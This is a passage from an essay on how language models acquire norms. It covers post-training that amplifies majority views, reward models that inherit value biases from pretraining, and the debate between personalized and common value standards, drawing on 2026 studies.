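The third premise does not account for prompts that narrow the mixture. If a prompt shows that the author is a campaigner, a good predictor continues with text that pursues the campaigner's aims. The rewards that Li and colleagues extracted also changed with the prompt. So norms can guide text in one context even if no single objective covers all contexts.

A developer can also build an objective from learned norms. For example, a system could have a language model estimate how strongly people would approve of each possible action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. The objective would come from the developer, who would use the corpus as a source of information about what people approve of.

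Such a system would need consistent estimates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's judgements about a person's preferences for flights, rentals and hotels fit any utility measured in dollars. If the person has such a utility but the judgements don't fit one, at least one type of question must produce wrong estimates. Estimates that pass the test could still be consistently wrong.

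### What later training selects

The fourth premise is the least secure, because developers use later training to make some behaviour more likely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains how this can turn a small majority into a near-certainty, much as maximizing the log-probability reward did for YY in the two-author corpus. Suppose 60 per cent of a base model's answers endorse promise-keeping, and the fitted reward is ln 1.5 higher for endorsing it than for not endorsing it, as a 60–40 split of comparisons would imply. If the penalty for departing from the base model has a weight of 0.1, about 99 per cent of the trained model's answers endorse promise-keeping.

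Three models trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions, including questions on topics left out of the training. With more training, they also became worse at expressing the opposite view when instructed to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training them to recognize the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default mostly unchanged.

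A model trained on mixed opinions can also become one-sided. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They varied the share of answers from one group between 0 and 100 per cent. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. This happened even with supervised fine-tuning, which has the same objective as behaviour cloning and would reproduce the mixture in the ideal case. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the shares in the training data.

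How easily developers can reverse such a preference depends on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data made the models neutral again, whatever their earlier leaning. With direct preference optimization, balanced data barely changed their leaning, and they leaned strongly the other way only when the opposing group had a clear majority in the data.

The objective that developers use to shape a model's norms can contain leanings from an earlier pre-training corpus. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, which developers use to score answers during later training. Those built on Llama models gave higher scores to words related to agency, while those built on Gemma models gave higher scores to words related to communion, or connection with others. The difference remained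 when both kinds were trained in the same way on identical preference data.

### Personalized values or a common standard

If the corpus doesn't settle which norms a system should follow, developers could adapt it to each user or apply one standard to everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for adapting to each user. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, a system trained on their pooled preferences will serve the minority badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a poor fit on all three, and the average user, like the representative individual in economics, may not resemble anyone.

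The main argument for a common standard is that people need to know what to expect from a system and be able to hold its developers to account. Auditors would struggle to check a system that behaves differently for every user. Personalized systems could also reinforce users' existing beliefs, or use what they learn about people to manipulate them. Gârbacea proposes letting style and level of detail vary while keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Topics that involve values would fall in between and need safeguards such as transparency and user control.

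This works well for the length of an explanation, which mainly affects the person who reads it. It is harder to apply to promises, because the advice Sam gets also affects Sam's friend. If Sam's assistant adopts Sam's view of promises and the friend's assistant adopts the friend's, each may tell its user that the other person is in the wrong. A common standard would give both users the same answer, but someone would have to choose it.

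One way to choose is through public deliberation. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. Another way is to set a target share for each view. Dierking and colleagues propose maximizing reward while keeping the share of answers from each perspective close to its target. For a question like Sam's, a developer could set the targets to the population's 35, 25 and 40 per cent, or give each view an equal share.

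A reward can also combine shared and personal elements. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., 2026) extracts a few directions along which people's preferences vary, without needing to know who made which choice. The method then weights these directions for a new user based on their answers to some questions. In simulated driving and robot tasks, this produced rewards suited to individual users. But the shared part is only a list of what people care about, and two users can care about the same thing in opposite ways. For example, promises could matter a great deal both to someone who wants to keep them and to someone who resents being bound by them.
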